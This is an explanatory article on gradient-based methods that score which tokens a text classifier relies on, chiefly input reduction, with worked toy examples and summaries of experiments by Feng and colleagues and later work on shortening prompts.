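# Input reduction and HotFlip: finding the tokens a text classifier relies on, and how altered gradients mislead both methods

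## How gradients are used to score the tokens in a text

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular text got its label. Input reduction and HotFlip are two methods for finding out which words in a text a classifier relies on. Input reduction deletes words as long as the prediction stays the same, and HotFlip picks the word swap that should change the prediction most. Both usually choose the words using gradients, which come from the same calculus that trains the network. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can alter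 those gradients while leaving the predictions almost unchanged, and that both methods then single out unimportant words.

### From a text to a label

A text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or characters. For example, BERT, a Google language model that many classifiers build on, splits "midlife" into "mid" and "life". The classifier then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers (usually hundreds) that represents the token in later calculations. It uses the embeddings to compute a score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities. This process, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the classifier's confidence.

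An invented classifier, small enough to work out by hand, makes this concrete. Each token has an embedding of two numbers, (a, b). The model adds up the a values and subtracts 1:

$$s = \sum_i a_i - 1$$

The classifier predicts "positive" if s is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The score s does not depend on b, which is 1 for stop words (very common words such as "the" or "is" that usually carry little content) and 0 for all other words. For the text "the acting is truly great", the a values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. They add up to 3.1, so s = 2.1 and the prediction is "positive". The logistic function turns this score into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−2.1)) = 0.89.

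Training uses a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. It is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.12 when that probability is 0.89 and 0.69 when it is 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A gradient is a list of rates of change. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's internal numbers to determine which way to adjust each one. An analyst instead keeps those numbers fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The loss gradient of a token is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number in that token's embedding changes.

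In the example, the score rises by 1 for each unit increase in any a and does not depend on b, so its gradient is (1, 0) at all five positions. The loss for the label "positive" falls as the score rises, at a rate of 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, so the loss gradient is (−0.11, 0) at every position. It is shorter than the score gradient and points in the opposite direction.

### Why the question comes up

Classifiers often reach high accuracy by using shortcuts. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this number describes the data and doesn't show whether a model trained on the data uses the word. They edited suspicious patterns out of the sentences while keeping the meaning,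 then measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Of ten patterns tied to a label, BERT exploited nine and its close relative RoBERTa six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns linked to contradiction that did affect BERT. On sentiment data, the same procedure found no exploited patterns. Finding which patterns a model relies on therefore requires examining the trained model.

Some findings are merely odd. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) studied a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the name "charles" triggered the label "yes or no". In *AllenNLP Interpret*, which presents an open-source toolkit for such analyses, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) reported a model that inferred a contradiction from the word "politics" and a sentiment classifier that made an error on the phrase "tony hawk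 style".

In other cases, the tokens a classifier relies on would matter in court. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or a physician, and removed nine tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from its training data to encourage a gender bias. An auditor of such a model would want to know how much the prediction depends on the word "she". In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) note that banks already have to audit their models and that EU data protection law is the most prominent case of a "right to explanation". They argue that fairness statistics aren't enough, because they often require a list of protected attributes drawn up in advance, which will probably be incomplete.

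### Three ways to score a token

The most direct test is to take a token out and see what happens. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with three sentiment classifiers and got very different sensitivities to the same words: erasing "greatest" had an average importance of 9.5 in the most accurate model and 0.7 in the least accurate. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the leave-one-out score as the drop in confidence. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted label y for the text x, and x₋ᵢ is the text without token i, then

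$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Without "great", the example's score falls to 0.1 and its confidence to 0.52, so the leave-one-out score of "great" is 0.37, compared with 0.01 for "the". A leave-one-out score is negative when the model becomes more confident without the token.

The drawback is cost. A text of n tokens takes n forward passes on top of the original one. A gradient computation yields a number for every token at once, from one forward pass and one pass backwards through the network. But the gradient has as many entries as the embedding, and an analyst wants a single number per token. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the common remedy, which is to multiply the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and add up the products. Writing eᵢ for the embedding of token i and L for the loss, the gradient-times-input score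 is

$$G_i = \nabla_{e_i} L \cdot e_i$$

The sign carries information. "Great" scores −0.11 × 2.0 = −0.22, and the minus means that the token holds the loss down, i.e. supports the label. (Feng and colleagues take the gradient of the output, which turns the signs round.) Wang and colleagues drop the sign and divide by the total, so that the scores of a text add up to 1:

$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{|G_i|}{\sum_j |G_j|}$$

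For the five tokens of the example, this normalised importance is about 3, 10, 6, 16 and 65 percent. Because of the absolute value, a token with a = −2.0, which would push hard towards "negative", would get the same |Gᵢ| as "great" in the same text. Normalising also cancels the factor 0.11, so the percentages don't show how small the gradients were. At a confidence of 0.99 the factor would be only 0.01, but the percentages would look just as definite.

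The gradient norm leaves the embedding out and takes the length of the loss gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla_{e_i} L \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (\partial L / \partial e_{ik})^2}$$

where k runs over the numbers in the embedding. Wallace and colleagues use it for the token scores in their toolkit. In the example it is 0.11 at every position, so it can't tell "great" from "the".

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, while the gradient multiplied by the input estimates how much the input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investment example. Suppose your capital in ten years will be 1.05 times what you put into investment A plus 10 times what you put into B, and you have $100,000 in A and $1,000 in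 B. The gradient is 1.05 for A and 10 for B, so the next dollar should go into B. But A contributes more to the final sum, $105,000 (1.05 × $100,000) compared with $10,000 (10 × $1,000) from B.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the gradient's norm or its product with the token's embedding is the better explanation. Madsen and colleagues observe that a norm cannot separate tokens that favour a label from tokens that count against it. They also report the objection that the embedding is not directly related to the model, so multiplying by it may make the explanation less faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues support including the embedding because training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings.

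All the gradient scores above compute the loss as if the model's predicted label were correct, even when it is wrong. Wallace and colleagues use the predicted label because they want to explain the prediction the model made. Scoring against the true label is error analysis instead. Li and colleagues scored against the true label, which let them list words whose removal helped the model, such as "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". If a classifier has only two labels and a single score, like the invented one, switching the label reverses the signs but doesn't change the normalised importance. With three or more labels, switching the label can also change how the tokens rank.

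### When a gradient can stand in for a deletion

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of embeddings, s = w·e₁ + w·e₂ + … + c, where w is a fixed list of weights and c is a constant. The gradient of s with respect to any eᵢ is w, so gradient-times-input is w·eᵢ. Deleting token i removes w·eᵢ from the sum and changes no other term, so gradient-times-input and leave-one-out give the same value for such a model. The invented classifier is one example, with w = (1, 0) and c = −1. Deleting "great" lowers its score by 2.0, which is the a value of "great".

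Its confidence is another matter, because the logistic function bends.

| Token | (a, b) | Drop in score on deletion | Drop in confidence on deletion | Drop in confidence that the gradient predicts | Normalised importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 3% |
| acting | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.029 | 10% |
| is | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 6% |
| truly | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 16% |
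| great | (2.0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.366 | 0.194 | 65% |

The gradient ranks the tokens correctly and predicts the small effects nearly right, but it predicts only about half of the effect of "great". Ancona and colleagues explain the general reason. Setting one input to zero changes the output by that input times the average gradient between zero and its actual value, while gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the actual value. Here the confidence curve is fairly flat at the full text's score of 2.1 and much steeper near 0, where the score falls when "great" is removed.

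Gradient times input can be wrong by more than a factor of two. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises with x until x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In a real network, deleting a token also differs from setting its embedding to zero, because deletion moves later tokens up one place.

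How closely a gradient score approximates the effect of deleting a token depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues removed randomly chosen parts of inputs and compared the predicted change in output with the actual change. For a very shallow network that classified film reviews, gradient-times-input and deletion agreed almost perfectly, because each word contributed nearly independently of the others. For a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the change wrong. Li and colleagues had already objected that gradient scores assume the model's score is linear, an assumption they considered far too strong. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, however, the gradient selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive leave-one-out search. One cannot tell from the gradient alone whether the approximation is good enough to rank tokens in a given model.

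### Saliency maps and two refinements

A saliency map displays importance scores on the input itself, for instance by shading higher-scoring tokens more darkly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made such maps for image pixels, using a single backward pass per image. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the same idea to word embeddings.

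SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. It does this because a network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between inputs that look identical to a person, and a local average may be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. For text, the noise goes into the embeddings.

Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from an empty baseline input to the real one. For text, the baseline is usually embeddings of all zeros. Multiplying the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline gives the scores, which add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

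Neither refinement changes the results for the invented classifier's score, since its gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. When applied to the classifier's confidence, integrated gradients divides a total of 0.62 among the tokens, the difference between 0.89 for the full text and 0.27 for the empty baseline. "Great" gets 0.40 of that, still 65 percent.

The plain scores are still used on much larger models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests gradient-times-input and a form of leave-one-out on six large language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses gradient-times-input and integrated gradients as comparison methods, on tasks that include film reviews. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also uses gradient-times-input as a baseline, but notes that maps of the plain gradient are often noisy and fail to pick out the relevant tokens sharply.

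A viewer still has to decide what the shading in a text implies, whereas the results of input reduction and HotFlip can be checked by running the model again. Input reduction uses the scores to choose words to delete, in order to find which ones can be removed without changing the prediction. HotFlip uses the gradient to choose a replacement that would change the prediction.

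## Input reduction: deleting words until the prediction changes

Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction to examine importance scores. They deleted the words with the lowest scores and expected the important words to remain, whereas analysts usually look at the words with the highest scores.

### The algorithm

1. Run the model on the full text and note the label it predicts.
2. Score every word by the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the model's confidence in that label.
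3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on the shortened text.
5. If the label is the same, keep the deletion and go back to step 2, scoring the remaining words afresh. If the label has changed, put the word back and stop.

The words left at the end are the reduced input. The method repeats step 2 after every deletion because the network's prediction depends on combinations of words, so deleting one word can change how much another matters. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" makes "bad" push the prediction toward negative instead of positive.

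Input reduction uses the scores only to choose which word to try deleting next. It keeps a deletion only if the model still predicts the original label in the forward pass in step 4, so the remaining words are always sufficient to produce that label, however bad the scores are. But bad scores can stop the process early, by selecting a word needed for the original label while dispensable words remain. They can also lead to a sufficient set that leaves out the word that mattered most in the full text.

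For the invented classifier and the text "the acting is truly great", the steps go like this:

| Word deleted | Text that remains | Score s | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | the acting is truly great | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| the | acting is truly great | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| is | acting truly great | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| acting | truly great | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| truly | great | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| great | (empty) | −1.0 | 0.27 |

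The last deletion changes the label to "negative", so the method restores "great" and returns it as the reduced input. The confidence fell from 0.89 to 0.73, which the rule allows because it only requires the label to stay the same. "Great" is enough for the label, but the model also used the four deleted words, which together added 1.1 to the score of the full text.

### Cost and beam search

Using gradients reduces the computation needed. Each deletion takes one forward and one backward pass, because the forward pass that checks one deletion is also the first half of the next gradient computation. Cutting a 20-word text down to one word therefore takes 19 pairs of passes. Recomputing leave-one-out scores after every deletion would take 20 + 19 + … + 2 = 209 forward passes, including the checks, since scoring a word this way already means running the model without it. For a 200-word film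 review, the comparison is 199 pairs of passes against 20,099 forward passes. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the gradient method picked the same words as the exhaustive search.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can lead to a dead end, where the model needs that word but could do without another. Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest reduced inputs they could find, so they added beam search, which follows several partial solutions in parallel. At each step the search may delete any of the k lowest-scoring words, and it carries several shortened versions forward. The label still has to stay the same. For a text that currently has L words,

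$$k = \max(1, \min(5, L - 3))$$

With eight or more words there are five candidates for deletion, with six words there are three, and with four or fewer there is only one. Feng and colleagues chose a maximum of five because larger beams required more computation and gave comparable results. The search often ends with several different reduced inputs of the same minimum length. The example text has five words, so the search starts with two candidates, "the" and "is". It still ends at "great" because no other single word brings s above 0.

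### How short the texts became

Feng and colleagues tested input reduction on three tasks. In each of them the model reads two things, and they shortened only one.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Part they shortened | Model | Mean words left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | a paragraph and a question about it | question | DrQA Document Reader | 2.27 |
| SNLI | two sentences, to be labelled as in MNLI | second sentence | BiMPM | 1.50 |
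| VQA | an image and a question about it | question | Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 2.30 |

For SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph, input reduction kept a deletion only if the model chose exactly the same stretch. The method used only the model's own answers, not the correct ones. The model's confidence was slightly lower on the reduced inputs than on the originals for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for VQA.

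In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. In an SNLI example, the first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the second is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model labeled the pair "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.977. When only "dancing" was left of the second sentence, it gave the same label with a confidence of 0.706.

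People mostly could not make sense of the reduced texts. But the model also had the whole paragraph about Tesla as input. "Did" is sufficient only together with that paragraph, which may have supplied most of the information the model needed. An ordinary text classifier has only one input. Feng and colleagues report similar results for two tasks of that kind, sentiment analysis of film reviews and Quizbowl, a trivia game, though their detailed figures are for the tasks with two inputs.

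Reduced inputs often kept their predicted label when given to a different model. Feng and colleagues used BiMPM to produce reduced SNLI sentences, then gave 50 for each of the three labels to a model with a different architecture. It predicted the same label 81.3 percent of the time. The two models had presumably learned some of the same associations from their shared training data.

### Signed scores, absolute scores and gradient norms

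Implementations of input reduction differ in how they rank the words, and this can change the result. Feng and colleagues' score is signed, so words that count against the label score lowest and go first. (With a loss gradient, the word to delete is the one with the highest score.)

Take the text "slow but truly great", whose words have a values of −1.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 in the invented classifier. They add up to 1.4, so s = 0.4 and the model predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.60. Using the signed score, input reduction deletes "slow" first, which raises s to 1.6. It then deletes "but" and "truly", and the model's confidence on "great" alone is 0.73. Deleting a word that counts against the prediction can therefore produce a rise like the one in the Tesla example, although a neural network's confidence on a fragment can also rise for other reasons.

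An absolute score, like the normalised importance that Wang and colleagues use, ranks "slow" above "truly" because 1.2 is more than 0.5. Input reduction deletes "but" first, which leaves s at 0.3. Deleting "truly" next would lower s to −0.2 and change the label, so the process stops at "slow truly great". "Slow" is the only word in the text that pulls towards "negative", yet an analyst could easily conclude from this result that the classifier needs it to call the text positive. With a wider beam, the method would also have tried deleting "slow", but Feng and colleagues' formula gives only one candidate for a text this short.

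Wallace and colleagues say their toolkit's version of input reduction removes the word with the smallest gradient value. That probably means the smallest gradient norm, since the toolkit's saliency maps also use gradient norms. AllenNLP's input reduction uses a beam size of three by default.

In the invented classifier, the norm is the same at every position, so the order of deletion depends on how the program breaks ties. If it works from left to right, it reduces "the acting is truly great" to "great", as before. If it works from right to left, it tries deleting "great" first. The score is then 0.1 and the label is still "positive", so the deletion stands. Deleting "truly" next would change the label, so the process stops at "the acting is truly", with a confidence of 0.52.

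The same model and text can therefore give two reduced inputs that share no words. The forward passes correctly confirmed that each is sufficient to keep the prediction, but they don't show which contributed more to it in the full text. The leave-one-out scores do, with 0.37 for "great" and 0.06 for "truly", the highest of the others.

Wallace and colleagues also extended input reduction to models that make several predictions about one text. In one sentence, a model had tagged a person, an organisation and a location, so they ran a separate reduction for each tag. The words "named", "at" and "in downtown" were sufficient for the three tags, respectively. These results are easier to interpret than "did", since names often follow "named" and places often follow "in downtown". They also show that the model relies on the words around a name, so it would make mistakes whenever something else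 follows those words.

### Whether TextAttack protects stop words

TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language-processing models, includes a version of input reduction credited to Feng and colleagues. This version has a constraint against modifying stop words, such as "the" and "is". If that constraint applied to deletions, these words would survive every reduction, so their presence in a reduced input would not show that the classifier relies on them.

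However, the stop-word constraint has no effect here, although someone reading only the settings would think it protects stop words from deletion. TextAttack applies the constraint only to operations that swap one word for another, and its test for a swap does not count deletion. When a constraint does not cover an operation, TextAttack lets that operation change any word. Input reduction can therefore delete stop words like any other word, and whether one remains depends on the model and the order of deletion.

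TextAttack's version also differs from the original method in how it ranks words. It deletes each word in turn from the original text and runs the model, then tries deleting the words in the resulting order without rescoring them. A 20-word text takes about 40 forward passes and no backward passes. Since the ranking uses no gradients, altering a model's gradients cannot mislead it. However, the ranking can become outdated as the text shrinks. This never happens with the invented classifier, because each word adds a fixed amount to the score, and the result is again "great".

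TextAttack also skips any text that the model misclassifies. An analyst who wants to know why a classifier made a particular mistake therefore needs Feng and colleagues' original procedure, which does not have this restriction.

### Deleting parts of language-model prompts

A large language model writes text instead of picking a label from a list, so an equivalent of input reduction needs another definition of "the same prediction". Some work on shortening prompts is loosely related. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite a prompt more briefly, and accept the new version if the output is similar in meaning. The rewritten prompt can contain new words, so it doesn't show which of the original words the model relied on.

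In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) stay much closer to input reduction. They had Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, continue passages of about 39 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Then they tried deleting each token on its own and checked whether the model still produced exactly the same continuation. They randomly chose one of the deletions that preserved it and repeated the process on the shorter prompt. They stopped when no single deletion preserved the continuation or only one token was left.

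On average, input reduction deleted 61 percent of a prompt's tokens. That is a lot, given that the continuations were about eight tokens long and every one of those tokens had to stay the same, a stricter condition than keeping one label out of three. In a prompt that ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", it deleted "the Government for", and the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". It most often deleted common function words and punctuation marks. It almost never deleted the last token of a prompt, presumably because the continuation has to follow it. For five other models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, it deleted between 54 and 63 percent of the tokens.

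Because Rakotonirina and colleagues used no importance scores, a single round on a 39-token prompt requires generating 39 continuations, whereas the gradient version needs only one forward and one backward pass per deletion. Using no scores also means that when their procedure stops with more than one token left, every remaining token is necessary, in the sense that deleting it alone would change the output. Feng and colleagues' procedure doesn't guarantee this, since it stops when its candidates fail, even if another word could still be deleted.

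But a text in which every word is necessary may not be the shortest possible, and it may not contain the most important word. In "the acting is truly great", any of the five words can be deleted first without changing the label, so the random procedure deletes "great" first in one run out of five. That run ends at "the acting is truly", where deleting any of the four words would change the label. The other four runs end at "great".

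Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, delete larger pieces with delta debugging, which programmers use to find the smallest input that still crashes a program. The method divides the text into two pieces and tests whether either is enough by itself, then whether either can be removed. If neither test succeeds, it divides the text more finely and tries again, down to the smallest units. It can remove a long unnecessary passage in one step, while Feng and colleagues' method would need one step per word. It doesn't need gradients or access to the model's internals.

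They applied it to a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples of the task, in this case translating requests for Python code into logical formulas. They kept a deletion only if the model produced the same formulas as before for two test requests, and did so again in a repeat run. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two settings for the randomness of its output, they could delete an average of 65 percent of the characters in the examples, ranging from 38 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Labels such as "P1" survived more often than the passages explaining how one request related to the previous one.

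The 65 percent is an average over models that were all given the same 1,749 characters of examples, so it is weak evidence of how much text other few-shot prompts could lose. The larger models generally needed less of the text, but Mistral-Small-24B needed more than either of the two smallest models.

The classifiers of 2018 give the same label every time for the same text, but a language model's output can vary, so it matters to repeat the run. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times. Four of the six models reproduced the original formulas in all ten runs with the randomness set to zero, but only three did at the higher setting. Some shortened prompts that had passed both the check and its repetition still did not reliably produce the original formulas.

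## Why reduced inputs often look like nonsense

When input reduction cut a question about Tesla's money down to "did", the model still gave the right answer. Feng and colleagues ran two experiments with crowd workers to test whether people could see anything in such fragments that would justify the model's predictions.

### How people did on reduced inputs

Each task used 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. One group of workers did the task on the original inputs and another on the reduced ones. In the second experiment, workers saw an original with two equally short versions, one from input reduction and one made by deleting words at random, and chose the version they preferred. Workers who saw no difference would pick the one from input reduction about half the time.

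| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps the correct one. All other figures are percentages. In SNLI, "entailment" means that the second sentence follows from the first, and "neutral" means that it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it.

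The model was right on every reduced input because Feng and colleagues had selected examples it got right and input reduction kept its answers. It is therefore more informative to compare people's scores on the original and reduced inputs. These fell by about half for VQA and by more than 60 percent for SQuAD and entailment, but hardly at all for "neutral". Workers who couldn't tell how a fragment related to the first sentence may have leaned towards "neutral" or "contradiction", which would raise their scores on those labels and lower them on entailment. Workers' preferences were close to chance except in VQA, where the reduced questions seem to have kept a little more sense. For example, "What color is the flower?" became "flower?".

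### Overconfidence on unfamiliar text

Feng and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that models are overconfident. Training raises the probability a model assigns to the correct label of ordinary texts, but includes nothing to lower its confidence on fragments. They compare reduced inputs to the "rubbish examples" of image classification, such as pure noise that a network labels as an object with high confidence.

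In one SQuAD example, the question stops making sense early in the reduction. According to the paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model answers by choosing where in the paragraph the answer starts and ends, so it has two confidences, one for each position.

| Word deleted | Question that remains | Confidence (beginning, end) |
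|---|---|---|
| (none) | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

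The first deletion removes "Broncos", so the question no longer identifies the team, but the model still answers "Stanford University". In the full question, the leave-one-out scores of "Broncos" are −0.02 for the beginning of the answer and 0.01 for the end, so the model was evidently not using the team's name even before the deletion. It may have matched "practice" to "practiced at", which stands right before the answer. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model, not to the importance score that ranked "Broncos" last. The first step of the path reveals a real defect, although an analyst who saw only the final fragment would learn little from it.

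Overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation, because a classifier has to label any text, even an empty one. The invented classifier labels the empty text "negative" with a confidence of 0.73. The words in "the acting is slow" have a values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −1.2, so the score s is −1.6 and the classifier predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.83. Input reduction deletes "acting", "is" and "the", and then "slow" as well, since the label is still "negative" without it, which leaves an empty input. In practice, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that the most common reduced question for SQuAD was the empty string, at 40 percent. The model still had the paragraph, which was evidently often enough for it to give the same answer.

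The search also tends to leave fragments on which the model is confident, because it tends to start by deleting words that count against the prediction. High confidence on reduced inputs is therefore not evidence that a model would be as confident on random fragments.

Feng and colleagues tested whether overfitting caused the nonsensical fragments, since networks tend to become more overconfident late in training. They saved the SQuAD model after every pass through the training data and ran input reduction on each version. The earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have helped. Most of the reduced SNLI sentences also kept their label in a second model, so the fragments are not specific to one network.

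### Importance rankings that shift after each deletion

The second explanation is that deleting one word can sharply change the scores of the others. Another SQuAD paragraph describes how Death Wish Coffee won a free commercial in a contest sponsored by the software brand QuickBooks. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Input reduction deletes "contest" and then "QuickBooks", and the answer stays the same. "Advertisement" has the highest leave-one-out score of the remaining words after the first deletion but the lowest after the second, so the method deletes it next, leaving "What company won free due to?"

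Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. Let g be the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to the embeddings, and H the table of its second derivatives, which describe how fast the gradient itself changes. For a small change δ in the embeddings,

$$\text{change in confidence} \approx g \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{change in gradient} \approx H\delta$$

When the first quantity is close to zero and the second is large, the prediction stays the same but the importance scores of the other words change. These formulas only indicate what can happen, because deleting a word is not a small change. In the invented classifier, the second derivatives of the score s are all zero, so its rankings never change.

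The words left at the end are often not the ones that scored highest in the full text, partly because the rankings shift as words are deleted. A word that mattered a lot in the complete sentence can become dispensable once other words are gone. The last deletions depend on how the model handles a fragment of three or four words.

### Training a model to be unsure about fragments

If overconfidence is the problem, a natural remedy is to train the model to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples and then fine-tuned (trained further) the existing model to maximise

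$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples and rewards high probability for the correct label. The second runs over the reduced inputs x̃. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the labels, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three labels, it is 0 if one label has all the probability and about 1.10 if each has a third. The constant λ, which was at most 0.001, sets the balance between the two sums.

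| Task | Model accuracy | Words left | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70 → 62.75 |
| SNLI (mean of three labels) | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 46.97 → 48.92 | 47.61 → 55.49 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence on the fragment was 0.52 instead of 0.91. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. Some of the gain in human accuracy must come from the fragments being longer, but length can't explain the last column, because Feng and colleagues made new random versions to match the new lengths. The gains were uneven. On SNLI, human accuracy for "neutral" fell from 52.66 to 50.50, and in VQA the preference for reduced inputs barely moved.

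Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths improved neither the model's accuracy nor the length of its reduced inputs. To improve, the model had to train on the specific fragments it was confident about. Rescaling all of a model's confidences after training, a common correction for overconfidence, would not help either, because it lowers confidence on all inputs, not just the fragments, and doesn't change any predicted label.

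Longpre and colleagues applied a similar penalty to BERT. It made reduced inputs more readable but did not, on the whole, make the models better at answering questions. People could answer 43.5 percent of the reduced SQuAD questions exactly, up from 32.0 percent. Across models trained on six question-answering datasets, the mean F1 score fell by 0.2 points on each model's own training dataset, by 2.7 points on other datasets and by 0.6 points on questions designed to mislead. The effects varied a lot, and the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points on the misleading questions.

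### Evidence that the fragments carry information

Longpre and colleagues doubt that overconfidence explains the fragments. The language models BERT and XLNet had learned from large amounts of general text before they were trained on questions, and earlier research had found that such models estimate uncertainty more accurately. If overconfidence were the cause, the reduced inputs for BERT and XLNet should have been longer and easier to understand. But SQuAD questions shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet, compared with 2.0 for the older model that Feng and colleagues had used.

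In 85 percent of cases, though, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original, as one would expect from an overconfident model. A model that is better calibrated on ordinary texts may not be better calibrated on fragments that a search has selected for high confidence.

Their evidence that the fragments aren't arbitrary is stronger. They trained BERT on SQuAD ten times from different random starting points and compared the reduced questions from pairs of these models using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that two fragments share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity averaged 57.1 percent, compared with 13.8 percent for randomly shortened questions, and a third of the paired fragments were identical. BERT and XLNet agreed less with each other, at 29.8 percent, but still about twice as much as chance.

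Models trained on other data could also use the fragments. When a model answered questions reduced by a model trained on a different dataset, it closed on average 46.6 percent of the gap between its score on randomly shortened questions and its score on full ones. People gave exactly the right answer to 32 percent of BERT's reduced questions, compared with 17 percent of the randomly shortened ones. One question asked for the name of the United Kingdom's "sole remaining news cinema", and the model needed only "news". The accompanying paragraph mentions a "last surviving news cinema", so that word points to the right sentence. Many fragments that look like noise are probably keywords of this kind, which make sense only next to the paragraph.

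### Deletion creates unnatural text

A more basic objection to every method that deletes words is that the shortened text may be unlike anything the model has read, so the model's output might reflect the damage to the text as much as the loss of a particular word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google language model. They had fine-tuned one to classify the texts, and the other was the off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions.

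They deleted 10 to 50 percent of the tokens in sentences from film reviews, starting with the tokens that an importance score ranked highest. A shortened sentence counted as unnatural if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences, so about 1 percent of the originals also count as unnatural.

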